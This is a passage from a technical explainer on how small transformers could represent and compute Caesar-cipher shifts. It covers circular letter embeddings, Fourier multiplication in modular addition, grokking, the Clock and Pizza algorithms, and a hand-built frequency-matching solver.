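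Looking back a fixed distance is also a kind of rotation. Elhage and colleagues explain that if the position vectors follow sine and cosine waves, moving a fixed number of places along the text turns them by a fixed angle, so the query and key matrices can select any distance by applying the right turn. The layout works poorly without position vectors: Liu (2026), in *Sparse attention 2*, found that attention could not reliably pick out one particular earlier token in a long sequence. Messages of varying length cause a different problem, because the distance to the matching letter changes with the length of the message.

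Elhage and colleagues judged that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer language model copied to a significant degree, raising the score of whatever token they attended to. Copying is a shift of 0, so a head that applies a different shift needs the same circuit with a different OV matrix. This supports the guess in *Why does Claude Speak Byzantine Music Notation?* that a single head could hold a common Caesar shift.

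Trained language models contain heads that shift by 1. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) describes heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "A" into "B", in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. It traces the shift through the embedding, the first MLP, the OV matrix and the unembedding. The MLP is non-linear, but on this path it acts on one token at a time, so its outputs amount to a second set of embedding vectors and the shift itself is still a matrix multiplication. The paper did not treat "A" as the successor of "Z", so its results are not evidence that these heads perform a complete Caesar shift.

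Both layouts may have counterparts in these models. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) screened three models of about a billion parameters for successor heads by attention alone. In two, the best candidates put at least 78% of their attention on the current token. In the third, Pythia 1B, the top candidate put 91% on the previous token and 7% on the current one. Attention alone can't show that the Pythia head increments anything, so the comparison is suggestive at most.

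### A table and a circle

The simplest way to fill in the matrices is a lookup table that gives each letter its own dimension. E is the identity matrix, M is the matrix of zeros and ones that moves each letter to its answer, and U multiplies everything by s. The correct letter gets a score of s and the other 25 get 0. Changing a single entry of M from 1 to 0 erases the answer for "q".

A rotation solution uses two dimensions. It places letter p on a circle at the angle 2πfp/26, where the frequency f is the number of times the letters wind round the circle in one pass through the alphabet. With f = 1, neighbouring letters are 13.8° apart. Moving k letters forward adds θ = 2πfk/26 to the angle, and a 2 by 2 matrix does that for every letter at once:

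- new x = x cos θ − y sin θ
- new y = x sin θ + y cos θ

If the unembedding places the output letters on the same circle, the score of output letter c is

score(c) = s × cos(2πf(c − p − k)/26)

The scale s is the product of the input circle's radius, the output circle's radius, and any stretching by M. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c = p + k, up to a multiple of 26. With f = 1 and k = 3, a turn of 41.5° moves "y" from 332.3° to 373.8°, which is the same position as 13.8°, where "b" sits. The wrap from "z" to "a" therefore needs no separate step. In *Bigram 4*, Liu gives the same construction for a ring of tokens, with a rotation matrix for a step in each direction, and specifies a circle of large radius.

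The figures below give the size needed to assign the right letter a probability of 99%. They are calculations, not published measurements.

For the table, the probability is e^s / (e^s + 25), which reaches 0.99 when s = ln(25 × 99), or about 7.8.

On the circle, the highest-scoring wrong answers are the two letters next to the right one. Each scores s × cos(2π/26), or 0.971s, which is only 0.029s below the right letter's score. These two letters get nearly all of the remaining 1% of the probability, so 2e^(−0.029s) must be about 1/99, which gives s ≈ 182.

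At a smaller scale, the network still ranks the right letter first for every input, but gives it less of the probability. With s = 18, the right letter gets 41% and each neighbour gets 24%. Accuracy doesn't reflect this drop, so the training loss is the better guide to whether a circle is large enough.

### Several frequencies for the same shift

The formula works for any f that shares no factor with 26, because each letter still gets its own place on the circle and the turn by 2πfk/26 still carries it to its answer. Since f and 26 − f give mirror images of the same circle, the distinct choices are f = 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. With f = 9, a shift by k = 3 moves a letter 27 places, which is one more than a full turn of 26. The letters therefore stand in the order "a", "d", "g", "j", and the shift by 3 is a turn to the next place. A plot of these embeddings would not look alphabetical, but it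 would still contain the alphabet's order, with each letter nine places after the one before it.

Each of these circles needs a scale of 182 on its own, but the letters that are hard to tell apart differ. With f = 1, the near misses are one letter away from the right answer. With f = 5, they are five letters away, and letters adjacent in the alphabet are 69° apart. Adding the scores from both circles therefore helps the network separate letters that are close together on only one of them. If the scale is divided equally between the two circles, the margin rises to 34% of the total scale, and the total scale needed falls to about 18. Pairing f = 1 with f = 3 instead requires a total of about 38.

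The remaining frequencies can't do the job alone. An even f puts two letters on every point, thirteen places apart in the alphabet, and f = 13 only separates odd positions from even ones. Together they can, because f = 13 tells apart the two letters that an even frequency merges. The calculated costs are:

| Solution | Dimensions used | Total scale for 99% | Margin as share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
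| One-hot table | 26 | 7.8 | 100% |
| One circle, f = 1 | 2 | 182 | 2.9% |
| Circle with f = 2, line with f = 13 | 3 | 50 | 11% |
| Two circles, f = 1 and 3 | 4 | 38 | 14% |
| Two circles, f = 1 and 5 | 4 | 18 | 34% |

A perfectly even lookup table for a shift is also a rotation solution that uses every frequency. If the twelve circles from f = 1 to f = 12 each have weight 2 and the line f = 13 has weight 1, their weighted cosines add up to 25 at the right letter and −1 at every other letter. Multiplying these sums by 0.3 gives the same probabilities as the one-hot table with its score of 7.8.

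In terms of their logits, the rotation solution and the lookup table are therefore two ends of a range. A network with few frequencies has to share its parts among the letters. Removing the f = 5 circle from the two-circle solution, for example, lowers the probability of the right letter from 99% to about 28% for all 26 letters. A network whose logits use every frequency may have one dimension per letter, so that damage stays local, or it may spread the same table over shared dimensions. The two cases can't be told apart from the logits alone.

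### Narrow models and weight decay

A model with two numbers per letter must crowd the letters together. On a single circle, the margin shrinks roughly as 1/n² for an alphabet of n tokens, so the scale has to grow roughly as n², from about 28 for ten tokens to 182 for 26 and about 268,000 for a thousand. Two more dimensions allow a second circle, and if the tokens wind around it about √n times, the scale grows only roughly in proportion to n.

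Research on classifiers suggests that training spaces classes evenly when there are many more classes than dimensions. Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023) study such networks in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* and report that training maximises the smallest margin between a class and the rest. They prove this for a simplified model in which the vectors have fixed length. In two dimensions, the result looks like a circle. *Generalizing and Decoupling Neural Collapse via Hyperspherical Uniformity Gap* (2023) describes an image classifier trained on handwritten digits with two-dimensional features, in which the ten digits ended up about equally spaced around the origin. Pictures of digits have no cyclic order, so an even circle in a two-dimensional cipher network may be due more to the small number of dimensions than to the cipher. If the network is untied, the order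 of the letters around the circle is also arbitrary, by the relabelling argument.

Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights, and one might expect it to favour the table, which manages with the smallest scores. Whether it does depends on how many matrices the signal passes through. Describe the logit table by its singular values, the factors by which it stretches each of its independent directions. If a chain of L matrices has to multiply out to that table, the smallest possible sum of squared weights is L times the sum of the singular values raised to the power 2/L, a standard result in linear algebra. The one-hot table has 26 singular values of 7.8 each. One circle has two of about 2,366, and the pair f = 1 and 5 has four of about 115. At 99% probability, the calculated minimum costs are:

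| Matrices in the chain | One-hot table | One circle | Two circles, f = 1 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2: embedding, unembedding | 406 | 9,460 | 923 |
| 3: with one linear map between | 307 | 1,065 | 284 |
| 4: with value and output matrices between | 291 | 389 | 172 |

With only an embedding and an unembedding, the table clearly has the lowest weight-decay penalty. An attention head adds a value matrix and an output matrix between them, and the penalty for the pair of circles is then about 40% lower than for the table. With more matrices in the chain, stretching a few directions a lot adds less penalty than stretching many directions a little. The single circle never has the lowest penalty of the three, so weight decay favors the other two when a model has room to spare. These figures leave out the residual path, so they fit the look-back layout better than the other one, and training may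 not find the solution with the lowest penalty.

*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* also found that weight decay can produce geometric storage, but that it isn't the only cause. In a setting very close to the one here, a linear network with an embedding, a tied unembedding and one matrix between them learned the neighbours of each node on a ring of 15. Its embeddings had 512 dimensions, so it had plenty of room. With small initial embeddings, the network stored the ring geometrically even without weight decay. With large initial embeddings and a low learning rate, it stored a plain table, but adding strong weight decay produced geometry again. A higher learning rate also made the result more geometric.

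In most of these runs the network learned the links in both directions, whereas a cipher supplies only one. A small transformer trained on only one direction, which makes the task a shift by 1, also formed a geometry. The table was much easier to learn. With the embeddings frozen and a high learning rate, it formed within two training steps, while the geometry took a hundred or more.

The paper also argues that neither form of storage is much more compact than the other on a ring, which would make compactness a poor explanation of the geometry. When compactness is measured by the size of the weights, the argument relies on a lower bound for the geometric embeddings. A single circle of 26 letters with a margin of 1 exceeds that bound almost sixfold (again a calculation), so the bound is a poor guide to how large the weights for a plain circle must be.

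### Liu's ring of ten tokens

Liu's attention-only model of a ten-token ring takes one token at a time as input and has tied embeddings and no position vectors, so only its OV matrix can turn a token into its successor.

Liu points out that with tied embeddings and no map between them, each token could only map to itself. A token's score for itself would be the squared length of its vector. For the next token to score higher, its vector would have to be longer, and the one after that longer still. The lengths can't keep increasing all the way around a ring, because it leads back to the first token.

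The one-way version shifts each letter by 1 in a ten-letter alphabet. Its perfect score in two dimensions meant zero loss and a perplexity of 1. Perplexity is the number of equally likely options that would leave a model equally uncertain, so 1 means certainty. Softmax never gives any answer a probability of exactly 1, so zero loss here means a loss too small to notice.

The algebra of the rotation solution helps explain why Liu found many equivalent embeddings. On ten tokens, f = 1 and f = 3 both work. The tokens can start at any point on the circle and run in either direction. The circle can also be stretched into an ellipse without changing any score, as long as the OV matrix is changed to compensate. A researcher who looked only for a circle with the tokens in numerical order would miss most of the solutions.

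In the two-way version, the walk goes left or right with equal probability, so no model can achieve a perplexity below 2. Each token has two correct successors, so this is not a cipher, but it shows how much one or two extra dimensions can matter. With two dimensions, the perplexity stalled at about 3. The embeddings captured part of the ring, with 4 close to 3 and 5, but the overall arrangement was inconsistent. With four dimensions, the model reached the optimum of 2, and it still did with 100 or 1,000 tokens.

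In *Bigram 2*, Liu found that the four-dimensional solution was less dependable than the first post implied. Of 12 random starts, six reached 2.00 and the other six ended between 2.10 and 2.13. The map flipped the sign along two or three of the four directions in the successful runs, but along only one in the unsuccessful runs. Neighbouring tokens tended to have opposite signs along the flipped directions and similar values along the others.

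Such a combination can, for example, subtract the scores of a circle with f = 4 from those of a circle with f = 1. The token itself then scores 0, its two neighbours score 1.62 each, and no other token scores above 0. Subtracting the second circle cancels the token's own score and raises its neighbours' scores. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* reports the same zigzag pattern in its own networks, where it usually disappeared when the training data also linked each node to itself.

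Two dimensions can be enough for the two-way walk. In *Bigram 4*, Liu used a ring of 29 tokens and a non-standard model that averages the probabilities from two maps. Both maps were fixed to send every point to the opposite side of the circle. A two-dimensional embedding then reached a perplexity of 2.01 by placing neighbours nearly opposite each other. When an odd number of tokens are evenly spaced around a circle, the point opposite each token falls midway between two others, which can be its two neighbours on the ring. With ten tokens, another token occupies that point, which is a likely reason the original two-dimensional model got stuck.

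In the same post, Liu's model could represent the ring exactly, with one rotation matrix for each direction, but training from six random starts never produced a circle. When both maps started as the identity matrix with a little noise, the embeddings became organised first, at a perplexity of about 4.1, and the maps then changed until perplexity fell to 2. The one-way shift seems much easier to learn, because two dimensions were enough from ordinary random starts, but Liu tested it on ten tokens. On a single circle, 26 letters need a scale more than six times as large as ten tokens do.

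## How a transformer applies a shift it is given

A network that always shifts by 3 can store the rotation in its weights because the angle never changes. In the given-shift task, the angle depends on a second token, so the network has to perform modular addition, computing c = (p + k) mod 26 from the letter p and the shift k. For example, shifting "h" by 3 means adding 7 and 3 to get 10, the number of the letter "k".

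In a common layout, the input has three tokens (the letter, the shift and an equals sign), and the network gives its answer at the equals sign. Attention brings information about the letter and the shift to that position, and the network then has to combine them.

### Why adding two sets of scores fails

The simplest way to combine two tokens is to give each one its own list of 26 scores and add the lists. A transformer with no MLP, no normalisation and fixed attention weights can only do this, because every step from the embedding to the logits is linear. The following calculation shows that such a network can't get the whole table right, whatever its weights.

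1. Let A(p, c) be the score that letter p gives to output c, and B(k, c) the score that shift k gives to it.
2. Add up the scores of the correct outputs over all 676 combinations. Each letter meets each output exactly once, and so does each shift, so the total is the sum of all the entries in A and B.
3. Do the same for the output one place after the correct one. Each letter and each shift again meets each output exactly once, so the total is the same.
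4. If the correct output won in all 676 cases, the first total would have to be larger than the second.

The network therefore needs a step in which the effect of the letter depends on the shift.

### "H" shifted by 3

Multiplication is one such step. Put the letter and the shift on a circle of frequency f, and write w for 2πf/26, the angle of one step. Then

- cos w(p + k) = cos wp × cos wk − sin wp × sin wk
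- sin w(p + k) = sin wp × cos wk + cos wp × sin wk

These are the same rotation formulas as for a fixed shift, except that cos wk and sin wk now come from the shift token. When the shift is fixed, they are constants that training can store in a matrix. Here, each term is a product of two activations, which multiplication by a fixed matrix cannot compute.

With f = 1, each step is 13.85°, and "h" shifted by 3 works out as follows.

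| | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| "h" (7) | 96.9° | −0.121 | 0.993 |
| Shift of 3 | 41.5° | 0.749 | 0.663 |
| Sum (10) | 138.5° | −0.749 | 0.663 |

The cosine in the last row is (−0.121 × 0.749) − (0.993 × 0.663) = −0.749. It has the same digits as the cosine in the row above only because 3 and 10 add up to 13, which is half a turn.

The network then scores each output letter c:

score(c) = cos w(p + k) × cos wc + sin w(p + k) × sin wc = cos w(p + k − c)

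This step is linear, because cos wc and sin wc can be fixed weights in the unembedding. The letter "k" scores 1, its neighbours "j" and "l" score 0.971, "i" and "m" score 0.885, and "x", on the opposite side of the circle, scores −1. As with a fixed shift, adding a second circle widens the margin.

### The circuit for addition modulo 113

Nanda and colleagues found these steps in a trained network. They named the procedure Fourier multiplication, after the Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves of different frequencies. Their network has one layer, with a residual stream of 128 numbers, four attention heads and an MLP of 512 ReLU neurons, which replace negative values with zero. The embedding and unembedding have separate weights. They trained the network with weight decay for 40,000 passes over 30% of the pairs.

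Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had a noticeable amplitude in the trained embedding, and the later parts of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The map from the MLP neurons to the logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along each direction, the cosine or sine of the sum of the two inputs explained between 93% and 98% of the variation in the neurons' activity. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores explained 95% of the variation in the logits.

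A close fit might not capture what the network's output depends on, so Nanda and colleagues also altered the network and measured its loss, the error that training reduces.

| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 neurons with formulas built from a single frequency each | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP's activity | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
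| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions from the MLP's activity | 5.27 |

Removing the ten directions makes the network perform worse than uniform guessing, which would give a loss of ln 113, or about 4.73. The network performs better than the unmodified version when only the five frequencies are kept. This is strong evidence that the circuit computes the network's answers and that most of what lies outside it is leftover noise.

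Their account explains less fully where the multiplication happens. An attention head can multiply because it scales the values it reads by attention weights that also depend on the tokens. In two of the four heads, the attention weights and the values followed the same single frequency, 35 in one head and 52 in the other, so these heads formed products of waves. The softmax in the heads was almost linear, and replacing it with a linear function slightly reduced the loss. The other two heads cancelled each other's variation and simply strengthened all five frequencies. The MLP therefore seems to form the products for frequencies 14, 41 and 42, although a ReLU neuron cannot multiply directly.

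Other runs showed the same basic pattern. Four more networks with different random starts used three or four frequencies each, though which ones differed from run to run. Networks trained on other amounts of data, with two layers, or with moduli of 53 or 109 used two to five frequencies each. The fit was not always good. In a network trained on 80% of the pairs, two frequencies explained only 64% of the variation in the logits.

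Later work finds the same waves in different kinds of models. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examines a diffusion model that receives pictures of two numbers and generates a picture of their sum. Attention supplies the waves for each number, and the products of these waves appear in the MLP. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) reports waves in the sum of three numbers modulo 23. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks that add modulo 31 under different learning rules all rely on a small set of frequencies, though networks trained with one of the rules use more of them. The moduli 23 and 31 are close to 26 but, unlike 26, are prime.

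Describing the circuit as multiplication is still an approximation. *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026) returns to the five frequencies of the modulus-113 network and studies how the MLP's contribution to the logits changes when one input moves slightly off the values that real tokens take. True multiplication of points on a circle would preserve angles under such a small change. According to the title, the network distorts them and in places reverses their orientation. Because no real token takes these in-between values, the finding is more a reason not to take the word "multiplication" literally than a reason to doubt the account of the network's answers.

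### The late jump in accuracy

The network's long delay before it could answer unseen pairs is known as grokking. Knowing the circuit let Nanda and colleagues measure progress that test accuracy did not show. They calculated the loss with only the five key frequencies in the logits ("restricted loss"), and the loss on the training pairs with those frequencies removed ("excluded loss"). The two measures divide the run into three phases:

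- **Memorisation, up to about pass 1,400.** The network fits the training pairs without using the key frequencies.
- **Circuit formation, passes 1,400 to 9,400.** Excluded loss rises, so the answers to the training pairs increasingly depend on the key frequencies. Restricted loss starts to fall. The ordinary test loss hardly moves.
- **Cleanup, passes 9,400 to 14,000.** The weights shrink sharply, and accuracy on unseen pairs jumps.

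The circuit therefore exists well before the jump. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes noise from the memorised answers as hampering the general algorithm until then. The parts of the circuit may also form at different times. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) reports that, across studies of modular addition, the output weights usually form a visible pattern before the embeddings settle.

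Grokking needs limited data and some pressure towards simpler weights. At modulus 113, Nanda and colleagues saw delayed generalisation when they trained on 30% to 50% of the pairs. With 60% or more, the network generalised at once, and with 10% or 20% it did not generalise within 40,000 passes. It also never generalised without weight decay or another form of regularisation. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, worked in some runs, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights did not.

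Smaller moduli were harder to learn. At modulus 53, the networks failed to generalise with the original weight decay but succeeded when it was five times stronger. Nanda and colleagues suggest that memorising fewer pairs takes smaller weights, so removing the memorised solution takes a stronger penalty. A cipher has less than a quarter as many pairs as modulus 53, so it may need even stronger weight decay. Networks trained on 60% or more of the pairs showed no delay but still used the circuit, so a run without a delay can also have learned it.

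*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) builds on this account by treating the network as two competing families of circuits, one that memorises and one that generalises. It hypothesises that only these two families matter in modular addition. It measures the generalising family by projecting the logits onto the waves that Fourier multiplication would produce.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) derives how training changes a single neuron's weights. In a simplified version of the derivation, the push towards each frequency in the neuron's output weights is proportional to the square of that frequency's strength in the input weights. A frequency that starts out twice as strong as another would therefore get four times the push, which could explain why most neurons end up with only one frequency.

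A network may also lose its high accuracy later in training. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes a further phase, "anti-grokking", in which generalisation breaks down in a one-layer transformer the same size as Nanda and colleagues', trained on the modulus-113 task. Anyone training a cipher network should therefore test it throughout the run and keep earlier copies of the weights.

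### The Clock and the Pizza

If attention does some of the multiplying, a network without working attention should need another method. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Clock and the Pizza* with two one-layer transformers that add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had constant attention, so its MLP received only the sum of the two embeddings. Both reached perfect accuracy and placed the numbers on circles.

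Zhong and colleagues call Fourier multiplication the Clock, because it adds two angles as one does when working out the time three hours after ten o'clock. They call the method of the constant-attention network the Pizza. In the notation used for ciphers, their scores at one frequency are:

- Clock: score(c) = cos w(p + k − c)
- Pizza: score(c) = |cos(w(p − k)/2)| × cos w(p + k − c)

The Pizza takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle. For "h" and 3 at f = 1, the points are at 96.9° and 41.5°, so the midpoint is at 69.2°, half the angle of "k" (138.5°). The midpoint lies inside the circle, at 0.885 of the radius from the centre.

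The network still has to double the angle. If the midpoint is (x, y), one recipe that Zhong and colleagues give is:

- first coordinate: |x| − |y|
- second coordinate: (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2

This doesn't require multiplying one activation by another. Two ReLU neurons can produce an absolute value, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For "h" and 3, the midpoint is (0.314, 0.828), and the recipe gives (−0.514, 0.444), which points to 139.2°. That is less than a degree from "k" and more than 13° from any other letter. Zhong and colleagues found similar but more complicated circuits in the trained network.

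The Pizza's logits depend on the two embeddings only through their sum, so the same small change to either embedding has the same effect. In the Clock, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the value of the other. Zhong and colleagues compared these effects by measuring the average similarity between the logits' gradients with respect to the two embeddings. The similarity was 99% in the constant-attention network and 33% in the ordinary one.

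The Clock formula also gives the correct letter the same logit for every input, while the Pizza formula gives it a lower logit the further apart the two inputs are on the circle, because their midpoint is closer to the centre. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its logits, and the Clock formula about 75%.

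If two inputs are exactly opposite on a circle, their midpoint is the centre, which gives no direction. Using several circles helps because inputs that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. Keeping only one circle cut the network's accuracy to 33%. The network had also formed partner circles with twice the frequency, on which inputs that are nearly opposite on the original circle lie close together, but these had little effect on its final predictions.

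Zhong and colleagues varied the mix of constant and learned attention to see what determines which method a network learns. As the share of learned attention increased, the networks changed fairly sharply from learning the Pizza to learning the Clock. Wider networks needed a larger share of learned attention before this change occurred. Their explanation is that extra width makes the linear layers more capable, while an attention weight remains a single number. They also thought one network could use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

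Many of their networks did not clearly fit either description. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy had embeddings that counted as circular, though later work attributes much of this low share to plots that mix two frequencies.

### One algorithm or several

By the end of 2023, researchers had proposed several accounts of what networks learn when they add. *A Toy Model of Universality* had extended Nanda and colleagues' method to other operations, including combining permutations, and proposed one algorithm for all of them. A later study of networks trained on permutations found a different mechanism based on cosets. In modular addition, a coset is a set of numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by a given number, such as all the odd numbers.

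McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that cosets can unify these accounts. Their starting point is the single neuron. In a cipher network with f = 1, one such neuron might compute

ReLU(cos w(p − 7) + cos w(k − 3))

and add to the score of output c in proportion to cos w(c − 10). It responds most strongly to "h" with a shift of 3, less to nearby letters and shifts, and it favours "k" and the letters around it. Other neurons have other centres. The correct answer wins because it is the one that the active neurons jointly favour.

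Which letters count as "nearby" depends on the frequency. With f = 9, "a" and "g" are on either side of "d", so a neuron centred on "d" responds to them almost as strongly as to "d" itself. McCracken and colleagues call a group of nearby letters like this an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and the overlap of the groups identifies it. They call the whole procedure the approximate Chinese remainder theorem, after the theorem that recovers a number from its remainders.

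Their evidence covers MLPs and transformers of one to four layers, with both prime and composite moduli. Replacing first-layer neurons with single waves preserved perfect accuracy across a wide range of training settings. They also argue that a network needs only about ln n frequencies for a reasonable margin at modulus n, which would be three or four for 26 letters. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding instead learn all the frequencies.

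Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and deny that the Clock and the Pizza are different circuits. They group all the neurons that share a frequency and study the shape formed by the group's joint activity. They report that, across hundreds of circuits, networks with constant attention and networks with learned attention form equivalent shapes. The two papers share several authors, so neither independently confirms the other.

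Neurons of the kind above could produce either formula, depending on how their centres for letters and shifts are related. This can be shown by calculating the sum of many such neurons' contributions at one frequency. If the two sets of centres are spread evenly and vary independently, the sum is the Clock formula, even though no attention head has multiplied anything. If each neuron's two centres are equal, the sum is the Pizza formula. Constant attention forces the second case when letters and shifts share the same tokens, because the MLP can't tell which embedding came from which input. The calculation also suggests how the MLP in Nanda and colleagues' network could have formed the products that its attention heads did not.

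The unified account is persuasive about neurons, but it is general partly because of how it defines its terms. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that *any* neuron with a wave-shaped response satisfies their theorem about approximate cosets, so the more substantive finding is that most neurons follow a single wave. The comparison with the Chinese remainder theorem is also loose when the modulus is prime. One circle then already gives every number its own place, and extra circles only widen the margin between the correct answer and the others, whereas in the theorem no single remainder is enough to identify a number.

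The measured differences between the Clock and the Pizza do not depend on which description one prefers. A network whose scores weaken when its inputs lie on opposite sides of a circle will tend to make different mistakes from one whose scores do not, so the two formulas are more useful than the shared name for predicting errors on a cipher.

### What changes with 26 letters

When the modulus is prime, all non-zero frequencies are alike because each gives every number a separate place on the circle. The cipher's modulus is 26, which is 2 × 13, so it has three kinds of non-zero frequency. The table gives the calculated scores for "h" shifted by 3, for which the correct answer is "k".

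| Frequency | "k" | "j" and "l" | "w" and "y" | "x" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.971 | −0.971 | −1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.355 | −0.355 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.885 | 0.885 | 1 |
| 13 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

As with a fixed shift, each odd frequency below 13 can identify the answer alone, each even frequency gives only the answer's position modulo 13, and frequency 13 gives only whether that position is odd or even. At frequency 13 the sines are all zero, so the addition formula reduces to a product of two cosines, each of which is 1 for an even number and −1 for an odd one. For "h" and a shift of 3, both odd, the product is −1 × −1 = 1, so the answer's position is even.

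A network could therefore apply the real Chinese remainder theorem. An even frequency would show that the answer is 10 or 23, frequency 13 would show that it is even, and only "k" satisfies both. A network that learned just the even frequencies could not exceed 50% accuracy, because it would have to guess between two letters each time.

There seems to be no published experiment on modular addition with modulus 26. McCracken and colleagues tested several composite moduli, and their results point in different directions:

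- **66 = 2 × 3 × 11.** All the architectures preferred frequencies that form exact cosets. Frequencies 33 and 22, which sort numbers into two and three groups, needed noticeably fewer neurons.
- **91 = 7 × 13.** Over 100,000 random starts, the networks showed no such preference, and every frequency appeared about equally often. The prime modulus 89 gave the same result.
- **27 = 3 × 3 × 3.** This is the closest in size to the alphabet. The transformers trained on all 729 pairs, so the run can't show whether they would have generalised.
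- **62 = 2 × 31.** This has the same form as 26. It was one of eight moduli in a comparison that counted how many frequencies MLPs learned, which leaves open whether they favoured frequency 31, the one that separates odd from even.

Multiplication provides further evidence. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) notes that the non-zero numbers modulo 113 form a single cycle of length 112 under multiplication. Each is a power of 3, and multiplying two of them adds their exponents modulo 112. Except when an input is zero, the network's task is therefore the same as addition modulo 112 with the numbers renamed.

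*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that a transformer trained on this task approximately implements the addition circuit on the exponents, using frequencies 2, 8, 47 and 56. Only 47 gives each exponent a different position on the circle. Frequency 56 is half of 112, so it only separates odd exponents from even ones, as 13 does for letters in the cipher. Four frequencies picked at random would include 56 about 7% of the time, so its appearance in one network is weak evidence that training favors it. But the result shows that a trained transformer can use an odd-or-even frequency alongside ordinary ones.

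These results suggest that a cipher network is more likely than chance to use frequency 13, which sorts the letters into two groups, as frequency 33 does with the numbers at modulus 66. The even frequencies sort the letters into 13 groups. Some frequencies at modulus 91 also produce 13 groups, but networks did not favour them. A network that chose four of the cipher's 13 frequencies at random would pick 13 and three even ones only about 3% of the time. If networks picked this combination much more often over many runs, that would be good evidence that they use the exact remainder theorem when the alphabet allows it.

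An alphabet with an even number of letters also makes the Pizza's weakness worse. No two inputs lie exactly opposite each other when the modulus is odd, such as 59, but with 26 letters, each letter lies opposite the shift 13 places away, as "a" lies opposite a shift of 13. The two cancel exactly on every odd-frequency circle, including the line for frequency 13. A constant-attention network that relied only on odd frequencies would have no information about these 26 combinations, or 3.8% of the table, however many circles it had.

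An even frequency puts each such letter and shift on the same point, which is enough to determine the answer. The partner circles with doubled frequency, which mattered little in Zhong and colleagues' network, would then be essential for full accuracy. No one seems to have tested this calculation.

Two changes to the experiment would remove the problem. The first is to use a 29-symbol alphabet, which has no exact opposites. The second is to give the shifts their own tokens, which would let the network place letters and shifts on different circles. Its neurons could then have independent centres for letters and shifts and produce the Clock formula even with constant attention. If the errors of a shared-token network were concentrated on pairs 13 apart and disappeared with separate tokens, that would be direct evidence of the Pizza algorithm in a cipher network.

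## How a transformer finds an unknown shift from the text

Adding lists of scores works well for finding a hidden shift, because each letter of the ciphertext is a small piece of evidence about k. A "d" counts in favour of k = 25, because it would then stand for "e", and against k = 6, because it would then stand for "x". One attention head can add up this evidence over the whole text, with no MLP. When the shift is an input, however, a network can't get the whole table right by adding one list of scores for the letter to another for the shift.

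### The January 2024 challenge

*Monthly Algorithmic Problems in Mech Interp* (Callum McDougall, 2023) is a collection of puzzles for people learning mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's weights produce its answers. In each puzzle, the solver has to find the algorithm that a small trained transformer uses. McDougall published the last puzzle, on the Caesar cipher, on 1 January 2024.

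The transformer reads encrypted English and must name the shift, from 0 to 25, at every position. It has two layers with two attention heads each, and its training included weight decay. Spaces and punctuation stay as they are. The puzzle comes in three versions, with the same design but different training text:

- **Easy:** the 100 most frequent three-letter words in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, drawn in proportion to their frequency and separated by spaces.
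- **Medium:** the same words, all equally likely.
- **Hard:** random slices of text from the web, with punctuation.

McDougall's description of the design is inconsistent on two points. He calls the model attention-only but later mentions the extra difficulty that its MLPs bring. He also says that later positions are easier because attention is bidirectional, but bidirectional attention lets every position see the whole text. Later positions would have an advantage only if attention were limited to earlier text, since they would then see more letters. Anyone analysing the models should check both points in the accompanying notebook and weights, because an MLP would allow methods that attention alone can't provide.

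No solution for the trained models seems to have been published. The answer to the November puzzle came out with the January puzzle, but no puzzle followed that one. A later series with the same format, Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, had not included a cipher puzzle as of August 2026.

### A solver built by hand

In *LLM Foundations*, Dan Wilhelm worked on the same task but chose the weights by hand instead of training them. His model has one layer and no MLP, and it works in three steps.

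1. The embedding gives each of the 27 tokens (26 letters and the space) its own dimension.
2. A single head attends equally to every token so far and averages their vectors. Its OV matrix is the identity, so it passes the average on unchanged. At the last position, this average is the list of letter frequencies in the ciphertext.
3. The unembedding has one column for each shift, holding the letter frequencies one would expect in English text shifted by that amount. The score for a shift is the dot product of the two lists: multiply the matching entries and add up the results.

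In the table for shift k, the entry for cipher letter c should be the English frequency of letter (c − k) mod 26. With k = 3, for example, "h" gets 0.127, the frequency of "e", and "a" gets 0.0015, the frequency of "x".

The code in Wilhelm's draft does not produce these tables. For a shift of 2, it changes the first two entries and leaves the other 24 in place, so "e" still looks like the most common letter. For a shift of 0, it lists all 26 entries twice. Replacing `base_freq[rot:]` with `base_freq[:-rot]` fixes both errors.

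Squared error might seem a more natural measure of how well two lists of frequencies match. Wilhelm proves that here it ranks the shifts in the same order as the dot product. The proof is short. Write x for the ciphertext frequencies and r_k for the table for shift k. Then

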